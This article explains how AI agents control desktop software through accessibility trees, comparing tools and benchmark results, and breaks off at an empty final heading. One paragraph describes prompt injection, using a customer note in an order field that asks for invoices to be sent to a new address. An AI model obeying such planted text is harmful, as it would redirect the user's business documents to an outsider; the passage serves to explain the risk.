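# Accessibility-tree control of desktop applications by AI agents, and the permissions it needs

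## What accessibility interfaces are and why agents use them

An accessibility interface is an operating-system service through which one program can read and operate another program's controls. Operating systems provide it for assistive technology, mainly screen readers, which speak the contents of a window aloud or send them to a braille display for people who cannot see the screen. A screen reader has to report, for example, that a grey rectangle is a button, that it is named "Save" and that it is currently inactive. The application that drew the button is a better source for this information than the pixels on the screen. Voice-control software, which some people use because they cannot handle a mouse, also presses buttons and fills in fields through the interface.

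AI agents have recently become a second kind of client for accessibility interfaces. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions one after another to carry out a task a person has set. Many of these tasks involve desktop software that has no API, so the agent has to use the same windows, menus and buttons that people use.

For example, a bookkeeper might ask an agent to enter a due date of 15 January 2027 on an invoice in a desktop accounting program and then email the invoice to the customer. The agent has to find the right invoice, find the date field, replace the old date, save, and send the email through the program's own Send button or a mail client. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* lists invoice processing among the uses of its tool for Windows. The bookkeeper can correct a wrong date in a few seconds but cannot reliably recall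 an email.

### The accessibility tree and its elements

An application reports its controls as a hierarchy called the accessibility tree, in which each node is called an element. For example, a window may contain a toolbar and a form, and the form may contain fields. Ready-made buttons and lists usually come with a description, but developers who draw custom controls have to write the description themselves, and some never do.

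Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues (2026) write in *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* that screen readers have used accessibility trees for three decades. However, each operating system has its own interface for them.

The accessibility interface on macOS is the Accessibility API. It represents each running application as a tree of elements, with the application at the top, then its windows, then their controls. A client program can read an element's attributes (role, title, value, position) and perform the actions the element supports, such as a press.

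Windows has an accessibility interface called UI Automation, which *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes as a single tree with the desktop at the root and the application windows beneath it. Elements have properties, such as a name and a bounding rectangle, and control patterns, which define their behaviour. A client can press an element that has the Invoke pattern, and can read and often set the value of an element that has the Value pattern.

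Linux desktops use AT-SPI, the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface. Applications publish their elements over D-Bus, the message channel that Linux desktop programs share, and a registry tracks which applications are present. Each element has a role and a set of states, and offers interfaces such as Action, Text or Value depending on what it can do.

A language model takes in text, so an agent tool has to write the tree out as text, or serialise it. Thota's LUMOS, a prototype layer between a language model and Windows, does this in a compact notation. In that notation, with states and actions added, the date field on the bookkeeper's invoice might look like this:

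```
A7: role=Edit
    name="Due date"
    value="2026-12-31"
    states=(enabled, focusable)
    bounds=(412, 268, 560, 292)
    actions=(focus, set value)
```

A7 is a target reference, a short identifier that the agent tool assigns so that the model can name the element in a later action. The role is the kind of control, here an editable text field. The name is the label that a screen reader would speak, and the value is what the field contains now. The states show that the field accepts input and can receive keyboard focus. The bounds are the pixel coordinates of its left, top, right and bottom edges on the screen. The last line lists the operations available on the element through the accessibility interface. The Send button would have the role Button, no value, and a press action.

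An accessibility tree is only as useful as the information the developer supplied. Ramineni and colleagues point out that unlabelled buttons and images are common in real applications. If an element has the role Button and an empty name, an agent, like a blind user, can press it but has no indication of what it does.

### Two ways to operate a window

In screenshot-and-coordinate control, the agent tool takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model locates the due-date field and returns its coordinates, such as 486 pixels across and 280 down. The tool then generates a mouse click at that point and the keystrokes for the new date. These software-generated events are called synthetic input, and the system treats them as if they came from a person.

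An agent that works from the accessibility tree receives the serialised elements. To change a date, for example, the model returns the date field's reference, such as A7, and the new date. The tool then sets the field's value through the accessibility interface, a native action that doesn't use the mouse pointer.

One argument for using the accessibility tree is that screenshots are wasteful. Thota observes that an agent can infer that it can click a button from the button's purpose, state and location, without knowing its colour. The operating system often already has this information, but a model working from a screenshot must extract it from the image, which uses tokens. Tokens are the units in which language models process text, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers commonly charge by the token. Images use tokens too. Hermes Agent, an agent program from the AI company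 Nous Research, counts each screenshot as about 1,500 tokens, according to Nous Research's *Computer Use*. Thota argues from a prototype and a few case studies and reports no measured comparison, so this work does not show how large the saving is.

The tree can also contain text that a screenshot would not show. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a feature that captures the frontmost window and gives it to the model as context. OpenAI's *Appshots* explains that the capture can include text that the application makes available outside the visible scroll area, so the model would receive all of a long invoice without scrolling. But for Gmail, Google Docs and some other applications, Codex may receive only the visible image.

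Some applications expose little or nothing in the accessibility tree. According to Nous Research, trees are sparse or empty in modern Windows (UWP) apps, older Electron applications on Linux, and Mac programs that draw their own interfaces, such as Logic and Final Cut. It advises falling back to pixel coordinates in these cases. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of computer tasks across six platforms that can give an agent screenshots, the tree, or both. Its main experiments used screenshots alone, because every platform has them while the tree's metadata may be incomplete or missing. The paper also describes a wider trend among researchers towards agents that work from the image.

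Agents often read a window through its accessibility tree but act on it by other means. Hermes operates the desktop through Cua Driver, an open-source component that reads a window's tree and then posts synthetic input to the window in the background, without moving the user's pointer. In the usual mode, the model receives a screenshot in which every clickable item is numbered, and it replies with an item's number rather than a bare coordinate or a native action. A text-only model can work from the tree alone, in what Nous Research calls a degraded mode.

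However an agent reads a window, its input includes text written by other people. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in content an agent will read so that the agent takes it for an instruction. For example, a customer could use the notes field of an order to ask that all invoices go to a new address. The model receives that note in the same input as the bookkeeper's request, and nothing in the format reliably separates the two.

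### From screen readers to agents

These interfaces have also benefited people other than disabled users. Software testers adopted them early because a test script that presses a button by name is less likely to break when the layout changes than one that clicks at a fixed point. Thota counts testing among the original purposes of the accessibility and automation frameworks. On the Mac, hobbyists and professionals who automated applications used UI Browser, a program that has since been discontinued, to look through the same hierarchy.

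Someone familiar with an application has to write a test script's steps in advance, but a language model can read an unfamiliar accessibility tree and choose a step itself. In April 2025, researchers at Microsoft published UFO2, an early desktop system of this kind for Windows. It merged the controls reported by UI Automation with those a vision model detected in the screenshot. On the Mac, a small company's app, Sky, worked from the accessibility tree in 2025, until OpenAI bought it and hired the team.

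The large products followed in 2026. Anthropic released desktop control for its assistant Claude as a research preview, based partly on technology from a startup it had just acquired, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop*. In mid-April OpenAI added computer use to Codex on the Mac. According to the launch text quoted in Tsai (2026), several agents can work in parallel, each with its own cursor. On 1 October GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of computer use on macOS and Windows for its coding assistant Copilot. Google's Gemini app for Mac gained the ability on 19 November, the date of Appleosophy's *Gemini app on Mac gains support for computer use* (2026).

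Smaller and open tools have also appeared, including Cua Driver; agent-desktop, a command-line tool built on the accessibility tree; and Open Codex Computer Use, a macOS tool by the developer chenxinli001. Vellum's *Computer Use* documents a similar function in a commercial desktop app.

Agents commonly reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an application hosting a language model discover and call outside tools and data sources. Cua Driver supports MCP, and Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes computer use in Claude Code, the company's command-line coding agent, as a built-in MCP server. Because the format is shared, a developer can write one desktop tool and offer it to many agents. Ramineni and colleagues have proposed, but not built, an MCP server that would standardise the content as well. It would present the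 tree of any platform in one vocabulary and provide four tools to focus, activate, read and search for elements.

### What each product reads

Some vendors disclose much more than others. The table gives each vendor's own account, and the entries for Codex and Gemini draw on OpenAI's *Computer Use* and Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*.

| Tool | What it reads | How it acts |
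|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Screenshots; no mention of the tree | Clicks, typing, scrolling |
| Codex (OpenAI) | The screen, through the Screen Recording permission; no mention of the tree | Clicks, typing, navigation |
| Copilot (GitHub) | "Accessible app content and visual context" | Clicks, text entry, keys, scrolling, dragging |
| Gemini for Mac (Google) | Not specified in the launch post | Clicks, typing, menus and forms, in a background window |
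| Hermes with Cua Driver (Nous Research) | Tree and numbered screenshots | Synthetic input to background windows |
| Vellum's desktop app (Vellum) | Accessibility interface and screenshots | Clicks, typing, scrolling |
| Open Codex Computer Use (chenxinli001) | Screenshot and tree | Clicks, scrolling, dragging, keyboard |

Four of the seven makers describe a combination of tree and image, and Codex very probably uses one too. A reviewer who had tested Sky in 2025 tried the Codex version the day after its launch and reported in MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* that it works mainly from the accessibility tree, with screenshots and coordinates as a fallback. There is decent evidence for this, since the model's visible reasoning referred to the tree it was about to parse and the plugin's files still contained a program with Sky's name. The same reviewer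 warns that the trees are hard to work with because they return a great deal of text and the wanted control may be twenty levels down.

This holds for the Mac version of April 2026. Codex may work differently on Windows, though the source for this is one developer's personal blog. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a mainly visual loop in which the accessibility tree may serve as a supplementary signal.

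Claude looks like the clearest case of screenshot-and-coordinate control. According to Anthropic's page for the command-line version, a 3456 × 2234 laptop screen is reduced to about 1372 × 887 before the model receives the image. MacStories also places Claude among the agents that work from screen capture and simulated clicks. Anthropic presents this method as a last resort. Claude first tries an MCP server for the service, then a shell command, then its browser extension, and uses the screen when none of them applies. It would need the screen for software like the bookkeeper's accounting program, which has no programming interface of its own.

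Google's Gemini announcement describes an isolated background window with a live preview, but not what the model receives from that window. An older Google help text explains that users who share a window with Gemini can turn on the macOS Accessibility permission to let it read full browser pages, so the app had a use for accessibility data before it could click anything. Neither source shows whether Gemini's computer use draws on that data.

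Users must grant Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* permission to each third-party app individually, but vendors explain it differently. Anthropic says it lets Claude click, type and scroll. OpenAI says the same about computer use, but for Appshots it says the permission lets Codex read a window's text. Both explanations are accurate because the permission has long covered both reading and control. An agent that works entirely from screenshots may therefore have permission to read the accessibility trees of an accounting program and the mail client next to it without ever doing so. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reported that Apple began to change this arrangement in the second beta of macOS 27.3.

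## How an agent reads an accessibility tree and acts through it

An agent using an accessibility tree repeats the same cycle for every action. The agent tool captures the tree, trims it to a size the model can process, and gives each element a target reference. The model chooses a reference and an action. The tool then finds the live element that the reference points to, performs the action, and checks what changed.

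*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) calls this an observe, ground, act and verify loop. The paper argues that an agent working from screenshots tends to combine these steps into one guess at a coordinate, so nobody can tell afterwards which step went wrong. Its tool, Tactile, works mainly on the Mac. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCU, a similar interface from Microsoft Research for Linux, macOS and Windows. HCU gives a model three ways to operate a computer: code and shell commands, the accessibility interface, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard input. Cua Driver, which Hermes uses, runs on the same three operating systems. All three tools plug into an existing agent such as Codex, whose model still does the planning.

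### Capturing the tree and cutting it down

A raw tree is too large to send to a model at every step. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) includes a capture from a Linux desktop on which Chrome was showing a forum thread. Only 448 of the tree's 2,730 nodes belong to the page. GNOME Shell, which draws the desktop's top bar and dock, accounts for 2,041, and most of the rest are Chrome's tabs and toolbar buttons.

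The individual nodes are also long. The record for the thread's Upvote button has 19 attributes, including its text alignment and four empty fields about its actions. To press it, an agent needs the button's role, name and state, and perhaps its position.

The easiest way to shorten what the model reads is to capture less of the tree. HCU reads one window at a time, and the model can request only the window's main content or one branch of the tree. Even a single screen can have a large tree, though. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 192 elements on a Mac screen, in a tree seven levels deep, compared with about 22 elements and three levels on a phone.

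The next step is to filter the nodes. On the Mac, *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that gathers training data for computer-use agents, keeps only elements with interactive roles, such as buttons and text fields. It discards any element two pixels or less in width or height, and any whose text, description and value are all empty or consist of punctuation. These rules take little computation, but they rely on the developer having assigned the right role, so the filter removes a button that an application reports as plain text.

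HCU keeps every record it captured but shows the model a compact view. This view leaves out containers used only for layout, joins neighbouring pieces of text, removes duplicate labels and summarises long runs of similar items. Where two controls have the same name, it keeps enough of their surroundings for the model to tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues measured the token savings in three windows. In Chrome, the compact view took 1,016 tokens, 44% fewer than the 1,817 for a full rendering of the same records. The reduction was only 14% in the audio editor Audacity and 13% in the note-taking program Obsidian. The compact view kept all the target references in all three windows.

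The tree's format seems to affect the token count much more than this pruning does. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop tasks, supplies trees as XML, and its XML for the Obsidian window took 30,526 tokens. HCU's rendering of the window took 1,374 before any pruning. Hermes estimates 1,500 tokens per screenshot, so the XML used about as many tokens as twenty screenshots. A tree therefore takes fewer tokens than a screenshot only if the tool writes it in a compact format.

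Tactile gives the model a ranked list of candidate targets drawn from accessibility elements, text that optical character recognition (OCR) finds in the screenshot, and optionally regions of the image. If recognised text lies over an accessibility button, Tactile can merge the two into one candidate, which helps when the button has no name. It ranks candidates by properties such as whether they are visible and enabled, how good their names are, and whether they support an action.

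Any such reduction can remove an element the task needs. HCU lets the model search the full records for an element that the compact view left out. Tactile writes the full observation to a log, which doesn't help the task in progress but lets a developer find out later whether the right control was missing from the tree, filtered out or ranked too low.

The tool also has to define what a target reference stands for. A line number would be fragile because one new row in a list would shift every number below it, and a name is ambiguous when two controls share it. HCU ties each reference to an element before compressing the view, so compression can't change which element the reference means. Cua Driver's references are called element tokens. Each token belongs to one snapshot of the window, according to Tessl's *cua-driver*, a published copy of the instructions that agents receive for the tool.

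### What the tree omits or misreports

The tree contains only what the application reports. Wang and colleagues note that content an application draws itself may have no elements. Items in a long list may also be absent until they scroll into view, because many programs create them only then. A program with 4,000 invoices might report only the thirty on the screen, so an agent searching the tree for a different invoice could wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist.

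Liu and colleagues also list remote desktops, media timelines and image-only controls as gaps. Remote desktops are a serious gap for office work. The local computer receives a picture of another machine's screen, so its own tree may hold one element for the whole picture, even when it shows many buttons.

Apple's own software has gaps in its accessibility trees too. *ScaleCUA* reports that several built-in Mac utilities, most notably System Settings, draw controls in private layers that have no corresponding tree. The project recovered the missing controls with a model that detects them in screenshots. The gap may be partial or may have narrowed since. Wang and colleagues later tested HCU on 28 Mac tasks in System Settings and three other applications, and about half of all its tool calls used the accessibility interface, though they don't break that share down by application.

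Web pages can alter the tree through their markup. Seip and colleagues note that the `aria-hidden` attribute removes nodes from the tree and `aria-owns` moves them to a different parent. In their forum capture, a nested reply and the page footer were in the tree but had no coordinates because they were below the visible part of the page. An agent could read the reply but would have to scroll before clicking it.

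Some programs don't build a full tree until something triggers it. According to Chromium's *Accessibility Inspect Tools*, a developer must either start a screen reader or launch the browser with a special flag to inspect its tree. The Linux desktop Cinnamon leaves accessibility off. Cua Driver doesn't change Cinnamon's settings because, according to its developer, Cua, doing so can start the Orca screen reader, which would begin speaking to a user who hadn't asked for it.

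Wrong information in the tree can be worse than missing information, because nothing prompts the model to look elsewhere. Muryn and colleagues describe several common errors on the Mac. Elements stay in the tree after they have disappeared or a pop-up has covered them. Buttons appear as table cells or plain text. An element's reported box can be some distance from the control on the screen. That last error makes a click at the centre of the box miss, but a native action should still work because it doesn't use the position.

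Names are often missing as well. Form fields may be the worst case, judging by evidence from phones. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined a set of Android screens from 2024 and found that only 27% of the input controls that needed a description had one.

Muryn and colleagues counted how many Mac applications expose a good accessibility tree. People drew the boxes reported in each tree over the screen and judged the application by eye. They rated a tree as full if every element was present, in the right place and sensibly grouped. Of the 99 most popular free applications, 36% had a full tree, 46% a partial one and 18% none, though applications rated "none" could still expose the three buttons that close, minimise and enlarge the window. For a random sample of 452 applications, the paper's introduction gives 33% full, 27% partial and 40%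 none, but its results table gives 29%, 38% and 33%.

By either set, no more than a third of the sampled applications had a full tree. The real situation is probably worse, because the raters ignored whether elements had useful names. A partial tree may still be enough for a particular task. The bookkeeper's agent, for example, only needs the date field and the Save button to be correct. The count covers only macOS, so it doesn't show how Windows or Linux programs compare.

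### Falling back to text recognition and pixels

Since no tree is reliably complete, all three tools also use screenshots. Tactile always tries accessibility elements first, then the coordinates of text found by OCR, and finally the model's own reading of the screenshot. OCR can locate the word "Save" on a custom-drawn button, but it can't tell whether the word is on a button or whether that button is active.

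Cua Driver returns the tree and a screenshot together by default. Cua explains that the tree shows what the agent can act on, while the screenshot shows what the tree omits or gets wrong. The model can request the tree alone when it only needs fresh references.

HCU relies on the model to request a screenshot when the tree isn't enough. This saves tokens, but a model that sees only the tree may not be able to tell that something is missing. HCU marks information known to be unavailable and instructs the model to switch to pixels if one targeted search fails to find a control that is visible on the screen.

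*Screen2AX* instead builds a substitute tree from the screenshot. One model detects the controls, another describes them, and a third arranges them in groups. The result scored 77% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and spurious elements. A substitute tree gives an agent names and positions, but it isn't connected to the application, so the agent still has to click on coordinates.

### Choosing an action

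The model receives the task and the reduced tree, and returns an action and a reference to the target element. The element names and values in the tree may include text written by outsiders, which can influence the model's choice.

Tools differ in how many actions the model can choose at once. In LUMOS, Thota's Windows prototype, the model returns a single action and then sees the window again, so it can't write a long script based on guesses about later screens. HCU accepts up to 64 steps in one call, all within one window. This avoids many round trips to the model, but the later steps rely on a tree that the earlier ones may have changed.

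Models given the same desktop tools vary widely in how much they use the accessibility tree. Wang and colleagues gave four models access to HCU and recorded which desktop tools each one called. GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tool for 80% of these calls, Grok 4.7 for 68% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 51%. Claude Opus 5.5 used it for about 6% and worked almost entirely through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

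In roughly 30% of the tasks where GPT-5.4, Grok and Gemini used the visual tool, they used it only to take screenshots and acted on the desktop through the accessibility interface.

### Stale targets and the guard algorithm

The window can change while the model is deciding. A dialog may open, the user may scroll, or the program may rebuild its form after fetching new data. The target is then stale, so an agent that saved its coordinates will click whatever is now at that point, and one that looks up the field again by name may find a different field with the same name.

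Mixing methods makes this worse. A native action may open a dialog on top of a point the model chose from an earlier screenshot, or a mouse click may replace a control that the model knows by reference. HCU therefore checks every targeted action just before carrying it out. In plain words, its algorithm runs as follows:

```
for each action in the batch, in order:

    if the action names an element:
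        look up the live element behind the reference
        check that it is still the same element
        check that it can perform this action

    if the action uses coordinates:
        check that the model has a screenshot to go by
        check that the windows are still laid out as in that screenshot

    if any check fails:
        send no input for this action or any later one
        return fresh information, or request a new observation
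        stop

    otherwise, perform the action
```

If the accounting program has rebuilt its form and the old due-date field no longer exists, the lookup fails and HCU returns a stale-reference error. It doesn't touch the new form or substitute a field with a similar name. The model has to read the window again and choose a field.

When an action uses coordinates, HCU checks whether the desktop size, the visible windows, their stacking order, the active window or the windows at the target points have changed since the screenshot. In an example from Wang and colleagues in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, HCU rejected a batch of clicks because the layout had changed, and returned a new screenshot. The model worked out new coordinates, and HCU then carried out seven actions.

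The check on coordinates is weaker than the check on elements because it covers only windows, not the controls inside them. If a warning banner appears at the top of the invoice and pushes the form down by forty pixels, the window layout stays the same and the click goes to the wrong field. Thota describes a LUMOS feature that asks Windows which element lies at a given point. A tool could use this to confirm that the point still belongs to the due-date field before clicking.

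The check on elements confirms that the field is the same field, but not that it still belongs to the same invoice. Many programs reuse one form for different records. If the bookkeeper moves to the next invoice while the agent is working, the due-date field may remain the same element. The reference would then pass the check, and the agent would change the due date on the wrong invoice.

Stale targets were rare in testing, causing 88 of 10,783 desktop calls (0.8%) to fail in the GPT-5.4 runs with the standard version of HCU. But those runs took place on isolated machines where nobody else was using the keyboard. Seip and colleagues went further to prevent interruptions on their own test machines by turning off update services and closing any update banner before each capture. Stale targets are probably more common on an office computer in daily use.

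### Native actions and synthetic input

The tool sends a native action directly to an element. On the Mac, for example, it sends AXPress to a button, and the application responds as if the user had pressed it. This works even when the button is behind another window.

The operating system handles ordinary synthetic input the same way it handles input from a person's mouse and keyboard. A click reaches the topmost window at that point, and keystrokes go to whatever field has keyboard focus. If a chat window takes focus after the agent clicks a date field, the date the agent types goes into the chat.

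Cua Driver can avoid this by sending input in the background. According to Nous Research, the driver uses a private system function on the Mac to address events to one process. On Windows it uses the standard functions SendInput and PostMessage, and on Linux it uses a testing extension or a virtual keyboard, depending on the display system.

Some programs don't reliably accept input while their window is in the background. According to Cua, these include games, drawing-based applications such as the 3D program Blender, and applications that keep checking whether they have the focus. For these, the driver can raise the window, deliver the input and then bring the user's previous window back to the front.

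Background keystrokes also fail in some ordinary situations. On the Mac, pressing Return, Space or Tab in a field of a minimised window does nothing. Cua recommends setting the field's value directly or pressing the button through its element, which both still work. Under Wayland, the newer Linux display system, background typing on several desktops works only in fields that are editable through the accessibility interface.

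HCU prioritizes completing the action, using native actions where possible and bringing a window into focus if necessary. This suits a machine the agent has to itself better than one a person is using. Background operation has its own drawback on a shared machine, since the person and the agent can change the same window at the same time.

Native actions are also limited to the operations that an element's developer provided. HCU instructs the model to use the mouse for canvases, images and dragging, because the objects in a drawing usually have no accessibility elements for it to name.

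### Checking the effect

A successful reply from the accessibility interface often means only that the action was delivered. Wang and colleagues explain that AT-SPI on Linux reports that it invoked the action, which doesn't establish that the intended change took place. The program may have ignored the action or still be working on it.

Cua Driver reports this distinction with every action. An effect is "confirmed" if the driver read the new state back through the accessibility interface. It is "unverifiable" if the driver delivered the input but couldn't determine the result, and a "suspected no-op" if the action probably did nothing. Other labels cover partial effects and refusals. When an action isn't confirmed, the driver may recommend another method, such as clicking at coordinates or bringing the window to the front.

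Reading the value back can also mislead the agent. Cua warns that web content, programs built on the web-based framework Electron, and Catalyst apps (iPad apps adapted for the Mac) can echo a value they never applied. The date field could show 15 January while the program's data still held 31 December. Cua Driver reports such results as unverifiable.

The tree can also omit a value that is visible on screen. In a test of HCU with the image editor GIMP, the model typed "Square" into a field, but the tree didn't contain the new value afterwards. The model took a screenshot, saw that the text was there and pressed OK by its reference. If it had relied on the tree alone, it would probably have typed the text again.

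An agent also has to wait for the program to respond to an action before it observes the screen again. The simplest solution is a fixed pause, such as the two seconds that the test environment of Seip and colleagues waits after each action. A fixed pause wastes time when the program is quick and is too short when it is slow.

A wait step in HCU sends no input and pauses the batch until a stated condition is true. The model can wait for a window with a certain title, for an element to reach a certain value, or for something to disappear. When the specific change isn't known in advance, the model can wait for the window to change and then stop changing. If the condition isn't met in time, HCU stops the batch and reports how many steps it completed.

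After a batch, HCU compares the new tree with the last one it showed the model and returns the differences. The reply first lists the effect on each target, such as a checkbox going from unchecked to checked, and then any windows that opened or closed. The model can often continue without reading the window again. Since the differences include earlier values, they could also help someone undo a change.

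Models don't use these features well without guidance. HCU comes with instructions that Wang and colleagues wrote based on mistakes in earlier runs. GPT-5.4 accepted the default report of differences for 87% of its accessibility actions with these instructions, compared with only 0.2% without them.

The most awkward result is when the tool may have sent the input but can't confirm the outcome. HCU has a separate error for this and instructs the model to inspect the window before trying again. Repeating the input is harmless for a date field, but pressing Send again may email the customer twice.

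For anything important, the best evidence that an action worked comes from outside the action's own reply. In Cua's *Verify a desktop action*, the agent types a unique value into a small web page, and a separate program confirms that the page received it. Under HCU's instructions, the model should reread a saved file, or reload a web page to see whether the change is still there.

### Changing the due date both ways

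The bookkeeper's agent has found the invoice and has to change the due date from 31 December 2026 to 15 January 2027. It would take the following steps if it used screen coordinates.

1. **The tool takes a screenshot.** A notification may be covering the field. If the tool shrinks the image, the digits may become hard to read.
2. **The model finds the field and returns the point (486, 280).** It may choose the invoice date, which looks much the same and sits one line higher. The tool may also convert the point wrongly. Liu and colleagues describe how agents mix up screenshot pixels, the finer pixels of a high-resolution display and the system's own screen coordinates.
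3. **The tool clicks on that point.** The form may have moved since the screenshot. A check like HCU's would notice a new window but not a form that had scrolled.
4. **The tool selects the old date and types the new one.** Another window may take the focus. If the selection fails, the field may end up containing both dates in a row.
5. **The tool clicks Save.** This click can miss for the same reasons as the first.
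6. **The tool takes another screenshot, and the model reads the date.** The model may misread a digit, or the program may not have finished saving.

Through the accessibility tree, the steps are different.

1. **The tool captures the window's tree.** The program may have drawn the date field itself without reporting it, or accessibility may be switched off. The agent then has to use the method above.
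2. **The tool cuts the tree down and assigns references.** The date field becomes A7 and the Save button A9. The field may have no name, or the filter may have removed the label that would have identified it.
3. **The model asks to set A7 to the new date.** It can still pick the wrong field, though the names "Invoice date" and "Due date" are easier to tell apart than two similar boxes.
4. **The tool looks up the live element.** If the program has rebuilt the form, the tool refuses to act and the model reads the window again. If the same field now shows a different invoice, the check passes and the mistake goes unnoticed.
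5. **The tool sets the value.** The field may not allow this. Some programs also register a new value only after keystrokes or when the user leaves the field, so the date may appear on the screen without reaching the program's data.
6. **The tool waits for the value to change, presses Save and waits for a confirmation.** If the confirmation never appears, the tool stops and reports the failure.
7. **The agent reopens the invoice and reads the date.** This catches a date that the field displayed but the program never saved.

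In a simplified notation modelled on HCU's, steps 5 and 6 could form one batch:

```
set value   A7   "2027-01-15"
wait        A7   value = "2027-01-15"
press       A9
wait        text "Invoice saved"
```

A successful reply might begin like this:

```
effect:   A7 "Due date"  "2026-12-31" → "2027-01-15"
windows:  no change
```

This reply looks the same whether the agent changed the right invoice or the next one in the list. The model can reduce the risk of changing the wrong one by starting the batch with a step that waits for the invoice number to match the expected one. If the bookkeeper has moved on to another invoice, the wait times out and the batch stops before the date changes.

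## Reliability and cost compared with screenshots

To measure what the accessibility tree contributes, a researcher has to keep the model, the tasks and the agent's other tools the same and change only how the agent reads and operates a window. Few published comparisons do this, since most change several things at once. The best-known cost figure doesn't involve the tree.

### Removing one part of an interface at a time

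Wang and colleagues' ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, comes closest to a controlled test. They gave GPT-5.4 the full version of HCU, a version without screenshots and mouse input, and a version without the tree. The model attempted 361 tasks three times with each version, with at most 100 steps (model responses) and 30 minutes per task. The tasks came from OSWorld 1.0, a benchmark in which agents use Linux programs such as Chrome, GIMP and LibreOffice and software checks the result. The last row of the table shows Cua Driver with the same code tools.

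| What GPT-5.4 could use | Average score | Range over three runs | Steps | Input tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and code | 66.08% | 64.70–67.92% | 32.16 | 909,000 | $2.45 |
| Screenshots and code | 62.79% | 62.30–63.53% | 33.28 | 1,051,000 | $2.82 |
| Tree, screenshots and code | 65.59% | 64.95–66.16% | 28.60 | 941,000 | $2.52 |
| Cua Driver and code | 62.30% | 61.09–63.29% | 40.74 | 2,181,000 | $5.65 |

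The score was 3.29 points higher with the tree than with screenshots, a difference of about twelve tasks, and the cost was 13% lower. The difference in score is small but probably real for these tasks, since the worst run with the tree scored higher than the best run with screenshots. Three runs on the same tasks can't show how large the difference would be on other tasks.

Adding screenshots to the tree made no clear difference to the score. The version with screenshots scored higher than the tree-and-code version in two of the three runs and lower in the other. It needed 11% fewer steps, presumably because a model can sometimes find something faster in a screenshot than in the tree.

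All these agents could also run code, so the experiment doesn't compare an agent that has only the tree with one that has only screenshots. In the full version, GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its tool calls in the shell, so the tree had fewer chances to affect the results. The two setups also differed in both how the model read the screen and how it acted. With the tree, it got native actions, wait steps and reports of what had changed, while with screenshots it got mouse and keyboard input and a new image after each batch. Any of these differences could account for part of the 3.29 points.

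Interface details that seem minor can matter about as much as the choice between the tree and screenshots. When Wang and colleagues replaced HCU's mouse and keyboard commands with Claude-style ones, GPT-5.4's score fell by 2.03 points. A later version of HCU, with the same three ways of working but better waiting and reporting, scored 70.13%, which is 4.36 points above the version in the ablation. That gain is larger than the one from using the tree instead of screenshots.

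### Two tree interfaces with four models

Wang and colleagues also ran HCU against Cua Driver with three other models on OSWorld 1.0.

| Model | Score with Cua Driver | Score with HCU | Change in steps | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.30% | 65.59% | −30% | −55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.68% | 71.62% | −1% | −8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.67% | 67.57% | −17% | −44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.90% | 74.71% | −22% | −13% |

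HCU did better than Cua Driver with every model. But both read the accessibility tree, so the table doesn't show whether using the tree works better than using screenshots.

Claude Opus 5.5 gained 2.94 points even though it rarely used HCU's tree, partly because HCU led to more frequent desktop use. On about 79 tasks, Claude used HCU's desktop tools but hadn't used Cua Driver's, and its score on those tasks rose by 7.6 points.

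Gemini's large gain depends partly on the 100-step limit. It ran out of steps on 148 tasks with Cua Driver and on 93 with HCU, so a higher limit might narrow the gap. The smaller gains are also less certain than they look, because the paper reports repeated runs of both interfaces only for GPT-5.4, whose three scores with Cua Driver spanned 2.2 points.

HCU also beat Cua Driver on other systems, at about half the cost. HCU scored 80.86% on 111 Windows tasks, while Cua Driver scored 71.89%. On 28 Mac tasks, HCU completed 25 and Cua Driver completed 24.

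A test on WeaveBench, a set of 114 long tasks that mix code with desktop work, did include a baseline without the tree. GPT-5.4 scored 53.25% with HCU and 43.84% with the benchmark's official setup, which offers screenshots and mouse input alongside code. However, HCU scored at least 0.8 on only one more task (24 versus 23) and took about 50% longer. The official setup also used a different agent program, OpenClaw, so the tree wasn't the only difference between the two.

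### The longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks and two scores. Partial is the average credit per task, and Binary is the share of tasks that earned full credit. With GPT-6 Astra, HCU scored 72.37% Partial and 32.40% Binary, compared with 68.82% and 31.50% for Cua Driver. The difference in Binary is one task. The cost per task was nearly the same, at $10.03 and $10.05, although HCU made 30% fewer tool calls.

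With Claude Opus 5, Wang and colleagues could compare HCU with the official leaderboard, where most results come from agents that work from screenshots. HCU scored 72.06% Partial at $22.67 per task, against 68.31% at $28.43 for the official entry. This suggests that a hybrid interface can score higher and cost less than the usual screenshot loop. It is weaker evidence for the accessibility tree itself, because HCU ran inside Claude Code and the agent could use its shell and file tools. Claude Opus 5.5, the next model in the series, hardly used the tree when it had the choice.

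OpenAI's own result for GPT-6 Astra, 72.60% Partial, can't be validly ranked against HCU's 72.37%, because OpenAI tested the model internally on an offline subset of the tasks, while HCU ran on all 108. The same agent could score higher or lower on the subset than on the full set, depending on whether the omitted tasks were harder or easier than average. The difference of 0.23 points is also tiny, equal to a quarter of one task out of 108.

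### Adding the tree to a screenshot

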